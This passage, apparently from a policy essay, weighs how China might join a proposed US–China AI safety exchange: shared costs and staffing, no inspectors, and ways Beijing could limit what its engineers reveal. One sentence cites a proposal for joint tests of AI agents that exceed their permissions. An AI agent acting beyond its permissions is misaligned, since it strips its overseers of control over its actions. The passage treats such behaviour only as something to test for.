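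The exchange would set no limits on what China may train, publish or buy. China would pay half, appoint half the staff and host no inspectors, so its position would be unlike Russia's in 1992. China also has more reason to want such protections than it did a year ago, because some of its companies now keep their best weights private. Global Times itself suggests starting with mutual arrangements on incident reporting and on tests for AI agents that exceed their permissions.

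Beijing could still suspect that American engineers would use the workshops to learn how weak Chinese laboratories are. It could reduce that risk by sending university researchers who have never worked in those laboratories, as long as they could pass on what they learned. Beijing would also find out early whether Washington was serious. If the Commerce Department had not issued its list of permitted topics by the end of the third month, China could withdraw before its engineers had told the Americans anything.
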